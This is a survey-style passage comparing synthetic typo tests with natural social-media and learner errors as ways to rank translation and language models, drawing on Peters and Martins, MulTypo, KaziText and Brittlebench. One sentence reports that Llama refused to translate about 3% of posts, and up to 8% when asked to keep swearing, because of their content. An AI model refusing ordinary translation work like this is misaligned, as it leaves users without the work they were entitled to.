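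*Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of voice, with 8,959 computer-read questions and 186 real recordings. The recordings are a separate test, so a difference in ranking could come from either the questions or the voices. Sidiropoulos and colleagues compared the same questions in both kinds of voice in 2022, but nobody appears to have published that experiment for current assistants. *LuxSQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Luxembourgish, uses a few synthetic speakers and leaves a test with recorded speech to future work.

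## Language models as translators: character edits against social media text

Most of the translation and search systems described so far were small networks trained on a single task. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, posted in 2024 and published in July 2025, Ben Peters and André Martins tested larger models, including a chatbot. They gave four translators both synthetic typos and social media posts. The models ranked in almost the same order on both. But they also ranked in that order on clean text, and a spelling corrector that helped greatly with the synthetic typos made translations of real posts worse.

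The four translators differ a lot in size and kind:

| Translator | What it is | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | A separate model for each pair of languages, trained only on translated text | 74 to 235 million |
| NLLB | One model for 202 languages, also trained on translated text | 3.3 billion |
| Tower | A language model built on Llama 2 and tuned to translate between ten languages | 7 billion |
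| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's chat model, in a version from late 2023 | Not published |

None of the first three had any training aimed at typos, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained GPT-3.5.

### Four edits and one slope

The synthetic test starts from FLORES-200, a set of about 1,000 clean sentences with professional translations. A program alters between 10% and 100% of the words in each text by swapping two adjacent letters, deleting a letter, doubling a letter, or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The keyboard replacements use the German layout for German and the French layout for French.

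Peters and Martins scored the translations with COMET, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings. It compares a translation with the source sentence and a human translation, and the scores here are out of 100. They then fitted a straight line to the points each model lost as the share of altered words, p, went up:

COMET at p − COMET on clean text ≈ slope × p

They call this number the COMET-slope. A slope of −20 means that a model would lose 20 points if every word were altered.

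The slope mostly describes very noisy text. A least-squares line forced through zero weights each noise level by the square of p. If the levels are ten percentage points apart, the 10% level has 0.3% of the weight, while the levels from 50% up have 92%. Real text is rarely that noisy. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of language models as judges, cites an estimate that about a quarter of the words in text messages depart from standard spelling, which is high compared with most other kinds of writing.

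Peters and Martins tested four kinds of character edit on translation between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese, in both directions, which gives 32 combinations of edit and direction. OPUS has the steepest loss in all 32, and GPT-3.5 has the shallowest in 31. The loss also depends on the edit. Doubling a letter in every word would lower the scores of NLLB, Tower and GPT-3.5 by less than 8 points in every direction, but hitting a neighbouring key would lower NLLB's score by 20 to 26 points and Tower's by 24 to 37.

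It isn't clear why OPUS is so fragile. Its size and number of languages don't seem to be enough to explain it, because M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly on swapped letters, while an NLLB model of about the same size did nearly as well as the larger NLLB model. Tokenisation may be part of the reason. With a key slip in every word, the OPUS tokeniser produces 2.71 tokens per English word, up from 1.25, while GPT-3.5's produces 2.23, up from 1.24.

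### Reddit posts and normalised tweets

For natural errors, Peters and Martins used two collections of social media posts, each with a limitation. One is *MTNT* (Michel and Neubig, 2018), a set of Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese. Michel and Neubig paid professionals to translate the comments because no public set of naturally noisy text with translations existed. Karpukhin and colleagues' noisy training had made no consistent difference on these comments. Like most natural errors, the comments come without a cleaned version, so a tester can't isolate the effect of the errors.

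The social media text doesn't contain many misspellings either. Michel and Neubig estimated that 2.18% of its English words are misspelled. A later chapter on the same data, in the thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes it as having fewer systematic spelling errors than Belinkov and Bisk's test sets but more variety, including emojis and profanity.

The second collection, *MultiLexNorm* (van der Goot, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021), has clean versions of its posts but no translations. The posts are in 12 languages and language mixtures, mostly from Twitter, and annotators replaced each non-standard word with its standard form. For example, "u hve to let ppl decide what dey want to do" becomes "you have to let people decide what they want to do". Of the four altered words, only "hve" is what a single random edit would produce. The others are abbreviations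 or spellings that the writer presumably chose. The collection deliberately includes both typos and chosen forms.

What counts as non-standard is partly a matter of opinion. Van der Goot and colleagues cite one study in which annotators' agreement on which English words needed changing had a kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and another in which it was 0.59.

Peters and Martins used 1,967 English posts, 583 German and 531 Spanish. They report that 6.9% of words were altered in English, 8.9% in German and 7.7% in Spanish. Van der Goot and colleagues report the same figures for English and Spanish, but 18.0% for German. They give 8.9% for Croatian, so Peters and Martins may have copied that figure by mistake. The German annotators also corrected capitalization, which the English and Spanish sets ignore.

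Without human translations, Peters and Martins had to use quality estimation (QE), in which a network rates a translation from the source sentence alone. They had each model translate the original post and its clean version, then rated both translations against the clean version:

quality-estimation difference = QE(clean post, translation of clean post) − QE(clean post, translation of original post)

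A value near zero means that the non-standard words barely worsened the translation. The measure is a robustness gap like those in the earlier sections, but it is calculated without a human translation.

### One pair changes places

German is the only language besides English in both the synthetic test and the normalised posts. For each model, the table gives the COMET points it would lose if every word were altered (the COMET-slope without its minus sign), followed by the quality-estimation difference on the posts. Peters and Martins don't report rank correlations, so the taus come from counting pairs in their published results.

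| Direction | Test | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 | Tau with the posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Swap | 73.61 | 22.45 | 19.42 | 3.89 | 1 |
| English to German | Deletion | 69.40 | 22.13 | 18.42 | 6.59 | 1 |
| English to German | Doubling | 56.35 | 3.73 | 3.21 | 1.14 | 1 |
| English to German | Key slip | 74.13 | 26.20 | 28.64 | 8.19 | 0.67 |
| English to German | Posts | 6.54 | 2.73 | 1.74 | 1.15 | |
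| German to English | Swap | 65.80 | 18.20 | 28.54 | 4.36 | 0.67 |
| German to English | Deletion | 54.17 | 16.51 | 19.34 | 6.55 | 0.67 |
| German to English | Doubling | 35.17 | 4.02 | 4.13 | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| German to English | Key slip | 64.46 | 20.17 | 29.49 | 9.17 | 0.67 |
| German to English | Posts | 4.04 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 1.32 | |

GPT-3.5 always loses the least translation quality and OPUS the most. On the social media posts, Tower loses less than NLLB in both directions. On the synthetic test, Tower loses less in three rows and NLLB loses less in the other five.

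Tau overstates how well the synthetic and natural-error rankings agree. GPT-3.5 and OPUS are so far from the other two models that the order of five of the six pairs was never in doubt, so tau could only have been 1 or 0.67. Only the order of NLLB and Tower was uncertain, and the synthetic test got it right three times out of eight.

The posts don't settle that question firmly, though. Tower's advantage over NLLB is 0.99 points from English and 0.52 from German. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) disregard differences below about half a point on COMET and on its quality-estimation version, so the German result is very close to that threshold. Still, Tower also beats NLLB on the Spanish posts and on English posts translated into Spanish, so the direction is consistent.

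On the synthetic test, Tower is more robust than NLLB to character swaps and deletions in English text but less robust to them in other languages. This holds for German, French, Korean and Portuguese. It may be because Tower was built from Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English. The pattern does not appear in the results on social media posts.

The clean scores predict the order on the posts better than the typos do:

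| Direction | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, clean | 84.61 | 87.82 | 88.21 | 88.52 |
| German to English, clean | 88.24 | 89.31 | 89.62 | 89.64 |

In both translation directions, the order is GPT-3.5, Tower, NLLB, OPUS, the same as on the posts. Some of the margins are tiny (0.02 points between Tower and GPT-3.5 when translating from German), so the match is partly luck. But a developer who only wanted to know the order would have gained nothing from the synthetic test.

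The synthetic test shows how much more fragile OPUS is than GPT-3.5, which can't be seen from the clean scores. When translating from German, OPUS is only 1.4 points behind GPT-3.5 on clean text, but its score drops three times as much on real posts.

The synthetic test exaggerates the contrast, however. If losses rise in proportion to the share of altered words, the English-to-German slopes imply that at 6.9%, the rate in the English posts, OPUS would lose 3.9 to 5.1 points and GPT-3.5 only 0.1 to 0.6. The actual quality-estimation differences are 6.5 and 1.2. The two measures are only roughly comparable because their scales differ slightly, but the prediction is proportionally much further off for GPT-3.5 than for OPUS. GPT-3.5 can evidently undo a swapped letter almost every time, but abbreviations and slang seem to give it more trouble.

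### Three scores for the same translations

Peters and Martins also scored the posts with faux-BLEU and faux-COMET, which compare a model's translation of the original post with its translation of the clean post, used as the correct answer. Faux-BLEU counts shared word sequences, and faux-COMET compares meaning. A high score means that the errors had little effect on the translation, even if both translations are bad.

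| Direction | Measure | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Faux-BLEU | 82.1 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| English to German | Faux-COMET | 81.81 | 86.86 | 88.65 | 88.45 |
| German to English | Faux-BLEU | 75.4 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 83.1 |
| German to English | Faux-COMET | 88.44 | 87.54 | 89.85 | 91.86 |

For translation from English, Tower narrowly replaces GPT-3.5 as the most robust model. For translation from German, Tower is the least robust by faux-BLEU and NLLB is the least robust by faux-COMET, while OPUS ranks third by both metrics. So only quality estimation always ranks OPUS as the most fragile model on the social media posts.

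Agreement with the synthetic test changes accordingly:

| Measure on the posts | English to German: swap, deletion, doubling | English to German: key slip | German to English: all four edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-estimation difference | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Faux-COMET | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Faux-BLEU | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

For translation from German, the tau between faux-BLEU and faux-COMET is 0. Both measures score the same four models' translations of the same 583 posts, yet they agree less with each other than either does with the synthetic typo results. Peters and Martins suggest that NLLB preserves the wording of its translations while Tower preserves the meaning. That seems plausible, and if so, which of the two is more robust depends on what the translation is for.

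Nishimwe and colleagues found that CometKiwi, the network Peters and Martins used for quality estimation, handles very informal translations poorly. A model that translates slang into slang can therefore score lower for a style the reader might have wanted.

### Scores on Reddit

The Reddit comments allow a comparison for French, though only of scores, because without clean versions there are no gaps to calculate.

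| Model | English to French, clean | English to French, Reddit | French to English, clean | French to English, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | 77.51 | 89.21 | 80.07 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | 79.20 | 89.25 | 80.70 |
| Tower | 88.79 | 80.65 | 89.63 | 82.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | 81.33 | 89.45 | 84.72 |

On Reddit text, the models rank in the order GPT-3.5, Tower, NLLB, OPUS in both directions. The clean scores give the same order for translation from English (a tau of 1), but put Tower above GPT-3.5 for translation from French (0.67). The COMET-slopes for French match the Reddit order in four of eight combinations and swap NLLB and Tower in the other four, so their average tau is the same as that of the clean scores (0.83).

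The slopes predict the Reddit order better when they are applied to a realistic amount of noise. If 2.18% of the words contain a typo and losses are proportional to the typo rate, subtracting the predicted loss from each clean score gives the Reddit order in seven of the eight combinations. Tower keeps its clean-text lead over NLLB in all eight at that rate, but NLLB would overtake it in four if every word were altered. This is weak evidence, because the differences are fractions of a point and the rate is for the English comments only. But it suggests that part of the disagreement over NLLB and Tower comes from the heavy noise that largely determines the slope.

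When Peters and Martins trained OPUS a little further on translated Reddit comments, its scores rose to 79.37 translating from English and 81.67 from French, above NLLB's scores without that training. The training exposed OPUS to Reddit's slang, jokes and topics as well as its spelling, so the Reddit scores are not mainly a measure of resistance to errors.

### Correcting the spelling first

A developer whose translation model handles misspellings poorly might run a spelling corrector on the input first. Peters and Martins tried this with JamSpell, a fast conventional checker that looks at three words at a time, and with mT5-Large, a network with 1.2 billion parameters that they trained to correct misspelled sentences.

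Correction looked very useful for OPUS on synthetic typos. When at least half of the English words were altered, correcting the input with mT5 raised OPUS's French translations by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5's score fell slightly. Correction also seemed safe, because on clean sentences mT5 lowered no model's score by more than 0.11 points and JamSpell lowered none by more than half a point.

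On the Reddit comments, both correctors lowered the score of every model by more than a point:

| Model | No correction | JamSpell | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.51 | 76.42 | 76.41 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 78.09 | 77.88 |
| Tower | 80.65 | 79.17 | 79.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 79.68 | 80.16 |

A team running OPUS would have installed mT5 on the strength of the synthetic test and made its translations of Reddit comments worse.

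The heavy noise in the synthetic test only partly explains why the two tests disagree. At the Reddit rate of 2.18%, the slopes imply that typos lower OPUS's score by 1.0 to 1.6 points. A good corrector could recover some of that, and running mT5 on clean English sentences did not lower OPUS's score in French. So a synthetic test with a realistic error rate would still have shown a gain from correction, of about a point at most, when the true effect was a loss of 1.1 points.

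The FLORES sentences in the synthetic test are edited prose, so apart from the inserted typos they contain little for a corrector to get wrong. Reddit comments are full of names, abbreviations and slang, which a corrector may well change into something else. Peters and Martins give much the same explanation. They had trained neither corrector on social media, and the comments contain too few errors for a corrector's fixes to make up for the errors it adds.

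With Tower as the translator, correction improved some translations but worsened more. mT5 improved 29.2% and worsened 34.5%, while JamSpell improved 9.4% and worsened 23.8%. Always picking the best of the three versions would give OPUS a score of 78.65, still lower than its score after extra training on Reddit comments.

This doesn't contradict the success of Bing's spell checker on search queries, because every query in that test contained a typo.

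### Newer work on informal text

Newer systems have replaced all four translators, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with current ones. Repeating it with the same edits might not be very informative, because GPT-3.5 already lost only about 4 points in most directions with a swap in every word. If current models lose less, the differences between them will be too small to rank them by.

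Real posts still separate newer models, but different collections of posts separate them differently. Nishimwe and colleagues tested NLLB, a later version of Tower, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on four collections. With no special instructions, the models finished in these orders by COMET, as far as their account of the results implies:

| Collection | Direction | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| FooTweets | English to German | Tower, Gemma, Llama, NLLB |
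| PFSMB | French to English | Tower, Gemma, Llama, NLLB |
| RoCS-MT | English to French | Gemma, Tower, Llama, NLLB |
| MMTC | French to English | Tower, NLLB, Gemma, Llama |

The tau between the model rankings on PFSMB and MMTC, which both go from French to English, is 0.33. Between RoCS-MT and MMTC it is 0. Since rankings can differ this much between sets of real posts, there is no single natural ranking that a synthetic test could be expected to match.

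NLLB's high rank on MMTC has little to do with how it handles errors. Many of the tweets begin with a list of usernames, which the human translators kept but Gemma and Llama leave out. When Nishimwe and colleagues gave Gemma instructions that included keeping usernames, its score rose by about 9 points and it drew level with NLLB. Human translators also treated non-standard forms differently across collections, so the same choice can gain a model points on one collection and lose them on another. Those who worked on RoCS-MT turned most non-standard forms, including stretched words, into standard French, while those who worked on PFSMB kept stretched words, so that "ouiii" became "yesss".

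Llama also refused to translate some posts because of their content. It refused about 3% of PFSMB with no special instructions and up to 8% when instructed to preserve swearing. Adding synthetic typos to encyclopaedic or news text would not reveal these refusals.

RoCS-MT may also fill a gap that forced Peters and Martins to use two incomplete collections. They wrote that they knew of no set containing original posts, cleaned versions and human translations. RoCS-MT has all three, since its makers normalised the English posts before having them translated. Running current models on the original posts, the cleaned posts, and the cleaned posts with synthetic typos added would allow a direct comparison of robustness gaps on natural and synthetic errors. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026) extends the normalised posts to Asian languages, where one could at least repeat the comparison using quality estimation.

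Social media posts are hard to translate partly because of features that have no corrected version. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) tested more than 20 models on over 10,000 samples and found that even large models may struggle with slang, newly coined words and the tone of short posts. A new word spelled as the writer intended needs no correction, and a typo generator cannot produce one.

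Errors can also appear in the instruction rather than the text to be translated. In *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) added seven kinds of generated error to the instructions given to six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 500 passages for each of three language pairs. The correlation between translation quality and the damaged instruction's similarity to the original was 0.77 for uniformly random letter substitutions and 0.49 for spelling errors modelled on those people make. They conclude that models tolerate realistic errors better because their training data contained such errors.

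That may be right, but these figures are weak evidence for it. A correlation measures how regularly quality falls, not how far. The random errors also went up to a substitution at every letter, while the realistic ones stopped at a rate of 0.4, and a wider range by itself tends to raise a correlation. Phonetic misspellings, which are also meant to be realistic, had a correlation of 0.75. A program made all the errors, so the study compares two kinds of synthetic noise.

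The paper also found that, apart from GPT-4o-mini, the models mostly translated about as well with misspelled instructions as with correct ones, but they added explanations, repeated the source text or answered in the wrong language, which lowered their automatic scores. The choice between four correctly spelled instructions affected quality more than most of the realistic errors did, and the best instruction for one model was sometimes the worst for another. A ranking of models on misspelled instructions could therefore change with the wording of the instruction, even if the typos stayed the same.

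## MulTypo: typos generated to look human

Most typo tests so far alter letters with little regard for how people type. A generator that imitates typing more closely might produce model rankings closer to those from real errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues built a detailed one, MulTypo, for *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (posted October 2025, published at ACL in July 2026). It covers twelve languages, and both people and a language model judged its typos more natural than random ones. But nobody has tested whether its rankings are closer to those from real errors, and in the paper's one comparison with human misspellings, the random generator came closer to them.

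### How MulTypo makes a typo

The user sets a typo rate. MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words, rounds the result to get the number of typos, and then makes them one at a time:

1. It picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because longer words attract more typos. It skips one-letter words, digits and number words.
2. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0 and the second 0.1, and the weights rise evenly to 0.2 for the last letter.
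3. It picks an edit. Insertions have a 15.25% chance, and replacements, deletions and swaps have 28.25% each.
4. It checks that the edit makes sense (for instance, that it doesn't undo an earlier one) and halves the word's weight, so that the next typo will probably land elsewhere.

The third step depends on the keyboard layout. A replacement or inserted letter must come from the key directly to the left or right of the intended one. Two letters can be swapped only if a touch typist would type them with different hands, because such swaps tend to happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. Spaces can move too, so the German "der Teile" can become "de rTeile".

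Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "One of our number will carry out your instructions minutely." It has ten words, so a 10% typo rate means one typo. If MulTypo skips "One" as a number word, it has a 17% chance of picking "instructions" and a 7% chance of picking "of". In their example, it picks "instructions" and swaps the u, typed with the right hand, with the c, typed with the left. The result is "One of our number will carry out your instrcutions minutely."

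The paper's naive generator makes the same four edits without the keyboard rules, so it might produce "instrutcions" instead. The other misspellings in the table also follow from the definitions.

| Edit | MulTypo can produce | Only the naive generator can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | instrcutions | instrutcions (c and t are both left-hand letters) |
| Replacement | instryctions, instrictions | instrqctions |
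| Insertion | instruictions | instruqctions |
| Deletion | instrctions | no difference |

The naive generator can swap any of the 11 pairs of adjacent letters in "instructions", but MulTypo can swap only five. The keyboard rules don't affect deletions, which make up more than a quarter of MulTypo's typos. The rule about numbers exempts any word that contains a number word. Taken literally, that would include "money" and "often", which contain "one" and "ten".

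Even a perfect model of typing would not quite reproduce the errors in finished text, because people correct many of their slips. Zhao and colleagues took MulTypo's lower share of insertions from *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?* (2012), in which Baba and Suzuki logged the keystrokes of online workers writing about pictures. Baba and Suzuki compared 10,608 common misspellings from published lists with 44,104 English slips that the typists had fixed with the backspace key. The fixed slips were mostly wrong letters, often at the start or end of a word, while the listed misspellings were mostly missing letters, usually in the middle. MulTypo never alters the first letter, which fits the errors that survive, but unlike those errors, it makes as many replacements as deletions and is more likely to alter the ends of words.

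The typos also depend on the software version. The released package, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, can replace a letter with one from the keyboard row above or below, and users can change the share of each type of edit. Two studies that used MulTypo may therefore have tested different errors. The package's example sets a 25% typo rate but shows four altered words out of ten. This may be only an illustration, but it would be sensible for testers to count the altered words themselves.

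### What the raters judged

At least 15 people per language each rated 30 sentences as natural or unnatural. Half the sentences had MulTypo's typos and half had the naive generator's, at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. In English, people rated an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive generator's. The figures were 8.9 and 5.3 in German and 9.6 and 6.7 in French. MulTypo's lead was statistically significant in eleven of the twelve languages, but in Arabic the naive generator did slightly better. The model judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given the same instructions and produced much the same result.

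Those instructions made the test easier for MulTypo. They defined natural typos as mistakes that people might realistically make on a physical keyboard, for example because of its layout or adjacent keys. This closely matches MulTypo's own rules. Raters might have rejected a missing apostrophe or a word spelled by ear, although both are common in what people write. None of the 30 sentences contained typos made by people, so we can't tell how many of 15 real ones the raters would have accepted.

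The ratings also fell as the typo rate rose. A sentence can look unnatural even if each typo in it looks human, and two of the paper's three rates are far above anything in ordinary writing. Even the Czech learners' essays that Náplava and colleagues used had an error rate of 22.1%, and the rate in essays by native English-speaking students was 4.7%.

### Eighteen models under one generator

Zhao and colleagues tested three families of open models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. They tested three sizes from each family, from 1 to 13 billion parameters, and each size in both a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which had further training to follow requests. They used five tasks, each with at most 1,000 items per language, or 250 in mathematics.

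Typos lowered scores least when models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen's score on that task barely changed at a 10% typo rate, and OLMo's fell by less than 10 points even at 70%. In reading comprehension, Qwen's score fell from just over 50 to about 45 at the 10% rate. In school mathematics, it fell from about 40 on clean questions to about 27 at the 70% rate.

In the Gemma and OLMo families, larger models lost a smaller share of their scores. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models at a 10% typo rate, averaged over tasks and languages. Zhao and colleagues report the first two columns, and the losses in points are calculated from those columns.

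| Model | Score with typos | Share of clean score lost | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, large | 59.11 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| Gemma, medium | 48.50 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Qwen, large | 47.19 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Qwen, medium | 44.50 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| OLMo, large | 36.82 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| OLMo, medium | 29.16 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| Qwen, small | 27.86 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Gemma, small | 21.46 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| OLMo, small | 16.30 | 9.5% | 1.7 |

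Gemma's relative loss drops from 9.9% for the small model to 3.7% for the large one, mainly because the large model's clean score is more than twice as high. In points, the two models lose almost the same amount, 2.4 and 2.3, so relative loss can exaggerate the gain in robustness. Losses in points can mislead too, since a small model that is close to guessing on multiple-choice questions can't score much lower.

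Adding the lost points back to the MulTypo scores gives the clean scores. The nine models rank in the same order on both, so the tau between the two rankings is 1. Someone choosing among these models by average score would learn nothing more from MulTypo at this typo rate than from the clean test.

Instruction tuning raised scores but did not make the models more robust. Tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions at typo rates of 10% and 40%. On mathematics, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 at the 40% rate. Adding more solved examples to the prompt did not reduce the loss either.

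### One model on human misspellings

Zhao and colleagues tested all 18 models with MulTypo's typos, but tested only one, the medium-sized, instruction-tuned Gemma, with human misspellings as well. The misspellings came from WikiTypo, which Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected from Wikipedia's edit history in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. Zhao and colleagues inserted them into the five tasks at the same three rates and tested Gemma in English, German, French and Hindi. They also ran the tests on Gemma with the naive generator's typos.

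| Task | Typo rate | Naive | Human misspellings | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 10% | 56.25 | 57.65 | 55.83 |
| Inference | 40% | 48.83 | 50.20 | 49.30 |
| Inference | 70% | 40.67 | 38.80 | 43.20 |
| Reading | 10% | 74.83 | 73.07 | 76.58 |
| Reading | 40% | 63.20 | 63.62 | 64.90 |
| Reading | 70% | 56.20 | 52.65 | 61.85 |
| Exam questions | 10% | 35.73 | 37.80 | 43.43 |
| Exam questions | 40% | 33.20 | 33.90 | 37.52 |
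| Exam questions | 70% | 30.62 | 30.45 | 31.27 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 46.90 | 53.30 | 53.80 |
| Mathematics | 40% | 26.00 | 36.20 | 42.70 |
| Mathematics | 70% | 12.00 | 16.40 | 38.80 |
| Translation | 10% | 35.47 | 35.20 | 35.35 |
| Translation | 40% | 30.16 | 28.12 | 31.39 |
| Translation | 70% | 24.21 | 22.47 | 29.68 |

MulTypo's score lies between the naive generator's score and the human-misspelling score in only 2 of the 15 comparisons, and it is the highest of the three in 12. These results don't support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that MulTypo's effect generally lies between those of the other two, which they take as support for its use as a realistic test. The naive generator's score is closer to the human-misspelling score in 11 of the 15. On average it is 2.6 points away, and MulTypo's is 4.7 points away. Most of the difference comes from the 70% rate, and at 10% the two generators'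 scores are equally far from the human-misspelling score.

The naive generator also matches the human misspellings better than MulTypo does on which tasks lose the most points. Ranking the tasks by how much the score falls between the 10% and 70% rates gives the same order for naive typos and human misspellings, while MulTypo's order differs by one pair. The sizes of the drops differ more. Mathematics loses 34.9 points with naive typos, 36.9 with human misspellings and only 15.0 with MulTypo.

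Neither comparison is entirely fair. WikiTypo includes some edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, which can do more harm than a typo. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, but it's unclear from the paper whether the naive generator does too. If the naive generator changes them, some of its mathematics questions contained wrong quantities that no model could be expected to detect.

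The developers suggest that MulTypo does less damage because models have seen similar human typos in their training text. If so, misspellings from Wikipedia, which most models train on, should have been at least as harmless, but they did more damage than MulTypo's typos.

Calculating a tau between the generators would require testing several models on both, which the paper doesn't do. The only other comparison used a single Qwen model to compare MulTypo with the naive generator. The naive typos lowered its scores significantly more in reading and mathematics at every typo rate, and in translation at the 70% rate, but the differences on the other two tasks were not significant. So the evidence that MulTypo's typos look natural is fairly good, but there is no evidence that they produce a ranking of models closer to the one natural errors would give.

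### Error profiles from corrected writing

Náplava and colleagues generated their Czech errors in 2021 with KaziText, a program that takes its error frequencies from corrected writing instead of modelling the keyboard. KaziText also works for English, German and Russian. It covers eight kinds of error, including missing accents, wrong capitals, misplaced spaces and changes of word order, and has separate profiles for groups such as native pupils, second-language learners and people in Czech web discussions.

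Some of these errors are very damaging, and a keyboard model can't produce them. Lowercasing English text reduced a name-finding system's score from 91.7 to 49.0. People writing informal Czech often leave out all accents, which lowered a translation system's score by about 10 BLEU points.

The tests covered grammatical analysis, name recognition, Czech–English translation, reading comprehension and four tasks that classify or compare sentences. Náplava and colleagues used one main system for each task, so they could not rank different models, but they compared three versions of the translation system on both generated and real errors. The first was trained on clean text, the second was trained on text with generated errors, and the third was the first version with a grammar corrector applied to its input.

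| Version | Users' sentences as typed | Same sentences, corrected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with generated errors | 47.0 | 50.5 | 3.5 |
| Clean-trained, with grammar corrector | 44.1 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Clean-trained | 43.3 | 50.9 | 7.6 |

At the error rates of the original writing, the three versions ranked in the same order on the generated errors as on the users' 2,223 sentences (tau = 1). On the corrected sentences, the clean-trained version ranked first and tau with the real-error ranking was −0.33, so the generated errors predicted that ranking better. But the order of three systems would match by chance one time in six, and the version that ranked first on both sets of errors had trained on errors from the same program that made the test. The sizes of the losses can't be compared, because the generated errors were in news text and the real ones were in requests to a translation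 website.

Náplava and colleagues found that the amount of noise matters more than the mix of errors, based partly on tests at equal error rates. In those tests, error profiles from native pupils and second-language learners lowered translation scores by similar amounts, even though the two groups make different mistakes. The groups differ much more in how many mistakes they make.

### Typos combined with non-native English

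Many people who mistype also write English as a second language, but a typo generator doesn't reproduce their grammatical errors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of error in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*. They used a program that rewrites questions by rule to imitate beginners' English, for example by dropping articles and changing the word order. It has a different set of rules for each of eight first languages. They used MulTypo to add typos. They tested four models on six benchmarks, using the clean questions, each change alone, and both together.

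On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rewriting the problems in non-native English lowered scores far more than adding a realistic number of typos. The losses below are in percentage points, and those for non-native English are averages over the eight first languages, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Clean score | Typos, 10% rate | Typos, 70% rate | Non-native English | Non-native English and 10% typos |
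|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 19.6 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 20.2 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.2 | 2.1 | 19.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 2.7 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 20.9 |

On this benchmark, the combined loss was roughly the sum of the two separate losses, and a test with typos alone would have missed most of it. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, the combined loss was somewhat smaller than the sum, though on MMLU that was mostly due to Llama. Results on the open-ended benchmarks were mixed. On AlpacaFarm, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer, the combined loss slightly exceeded the sum for all four models.

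Robustness to typos was also a poor guide to robustness to non-native English. Liu and colleagues don't report rank correlations, but for four benchmarks their figures allow a ranking of the models by each loss, with typos at the 70% rate:

| Benchmark | Tau, typo losses and non-native English losses |
|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (preferred answers) | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.33 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.00 |
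| MT-Bench (conversation) | −0.33 |

With four models, none of these values is distinguishable from chance. Still, GPT-5.2's MT-Bench score fell the least of the four with typos and the most with non-native English.

Some of the losses probably have nothing to do with robustness. Members of the research team compared samples of the altered questions with the originals. With typos alone, 88.3% of the questions kept both their meaning and the information needed to answer them at the 10% rate, but only 63.3% did at the 70% rate. Between 60.0% and 73.3% of the questions in non-native English did, depending on the first language. A model that gives the wrong answer to a question whose meaning has changed may have read it correctly. The 20-point losses on arithmetic may therefore reflect the rewriting program as much as the models, and Liu and colleagues do not present them as estimates for real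 non-native writers.

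## Brittlebench: how far rankings move between synthetic tests

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is a larger suite than Liu and colleagues' and gives a better idea of how well synthetic tests agree with one another. It applies 15 kinds of change to existing benchmarks and measures how the scores and rankings of eight models shift. Researchers at Meta led the work, which appeared in March 2026 and was revised in October. The suite measures how much a ranking depends on the way a program alters the text, but it can't show whether a synthetic ranking matches a natural one, because it contains no natural errors.

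### Fifteen changes to a prompt

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, dropped stop words (such as "of"), random spaces, spaces around punctuation, merged words, split words |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the prompt |
| Added context | A persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Rewording | New words, new sentence structure, or a free paraphrase |

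The typo setting is severe, giving each word a 50% chance of being altered but leaving equations intact. The eight models are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, three sizes of Qwen3 and three Llama models. The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU.

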